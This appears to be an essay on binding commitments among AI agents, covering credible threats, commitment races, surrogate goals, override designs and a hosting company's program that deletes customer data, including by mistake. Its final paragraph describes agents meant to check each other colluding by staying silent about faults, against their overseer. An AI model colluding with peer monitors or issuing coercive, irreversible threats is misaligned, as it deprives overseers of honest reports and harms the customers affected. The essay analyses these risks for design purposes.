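An agent that can bind itself can make believable threats as well as believable promises. Suppose a hosting company's agent demands 30 from a customer and threatens to delete data that the customer values at 50. Deleting the data would cost the company 5 in lost business and gain it nothing once the customer has refused, so a customer that understands this refuses. But if the company has verifiably handed the decision to a program that will delete the data unless the money arrives, the customer pays 30 to avoid losing 50.

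Readable programs can enforce unequal terms in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player A could submit a program that cooperates half the time if B submits a specified program, and always defects otherwise. The program specified for B cooperates if A submits exactly that program, and defects otherwise. A then averages 4 and B only 1.5. B accepts because any other program would leave it with at most 1. Tennenholtz's theorem covers both this outcome and the fair one, since it includes every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could secure if the other tried to minimize that payoff.

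### Races to commit, and commitments made by mistake

In such a game, the player that commits first can choose the terms. For example, two agents might have to divide a prize of 100. If neither commits, they split it equally. If only one commits to fighting unless it gets 90, the other gives in and takes 10. If both commit, they fight and each loses 50.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
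| A stays flexible | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 90 |
| A commits | A 90, B 10 | A −50, B −50 |

An agent that sees that the other has already committed should give in, because 10 is better than −50. Each therefore wants to commit first, and software can do so within milliseconds. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo warned that agents may commit before they have thought carefully about the consequences.

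If neither can see what the other has done, this game has an equilibrium in which each commits 40% of the time. They fight in 16% of cases, and each has an expected payoff of 34, although both could have had 50.

A mistake can also trigger a commitment. Suppose the hosting company binds its program to delete the data of any customer whose bill goes unpaid by midnight. A customer pays on time, but the bank's confirmation arrives late. A human employee would telephone first, but the program deletes the data, which neither side wanted. If such delays affect 1 payment in 200 and the company has 10,000 customers, the program deletes the data of 50 customers who had paid on time in a single billing round. The threat was credible because nobody could stop the program, but that also means nobody can correct the error.

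### Limits on the power to commit, and what they cost

The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests replacing a fixed demand with a more careful commitment. In the game above, each agent would commit to fight only if the other refused a specified split. Any split that gives each agent more than 34 is better for both than what they expect from racing. But the agents must choose compatible splits. If one insists on 60 and the other on 55, they fight because the prize cannot cover both demands.

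The same agenda describes surrogate goals, which make threats less harmful without preventing them. The hosting customer's agent might adopt a worthless digital token and respond to threats against the token exactly as it would to threats against the data. If the token is slightly easier to threaten, the company has reason to threaten it instead, and carrying out the threat destroys nothing of value. This works only if the company believes the agent will behave this way, which is hard to show for an opaque model. Making threats easier could also attract more of them.

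Marketplaces could let agents make binding promises but not binding threats. The two are hard to tell apart, since "I will not sell below 90" may be an ordinary final offer or an attempt to extract a higher price from a buyer with no alternative. A ban would also prevent honest agents from using threats to enforce cooperation. The sanctioning agents in Diplomacy kept others to their contracts only because they were committed to retaliating, and Tennenholtz's program is itself a threat to defect against anyone who submits a different program.

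A human override prevents mistaken commitments from being carried out, but a principal that can cancel its agent's promise at will has not committed to anything. One compromise is to let the two principals cancel only together. Neither can then back out alone, but they can still stop an action that neither wants, such as the deletion after a late bank message. Joint cancellation does not help the victim of deliberate coercion, because the party making the threat will not agree to cancel it. For that case, an outside authority would need the power to intervene, and both sides would have to trust it not to release agents from fair bargains. Caps and expiry dates are simpler and limit the damage from any one mistake, but large or long-term deals need commitments that exceed them.

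Designers can also restrict what agents learn about one another, because agents sometimes use commitments against the people they work for. Two agents assigned to check each other's work may each gain by reporting the other's faults, yet both do better if both keep quiet. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation harms the overseer. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency between programs increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that remained after more successful programs had spread. Hiding the agents' code from each other would make such collusion harder, but it would also stop a buyer's agent from verifying that a seller's program will deliver.
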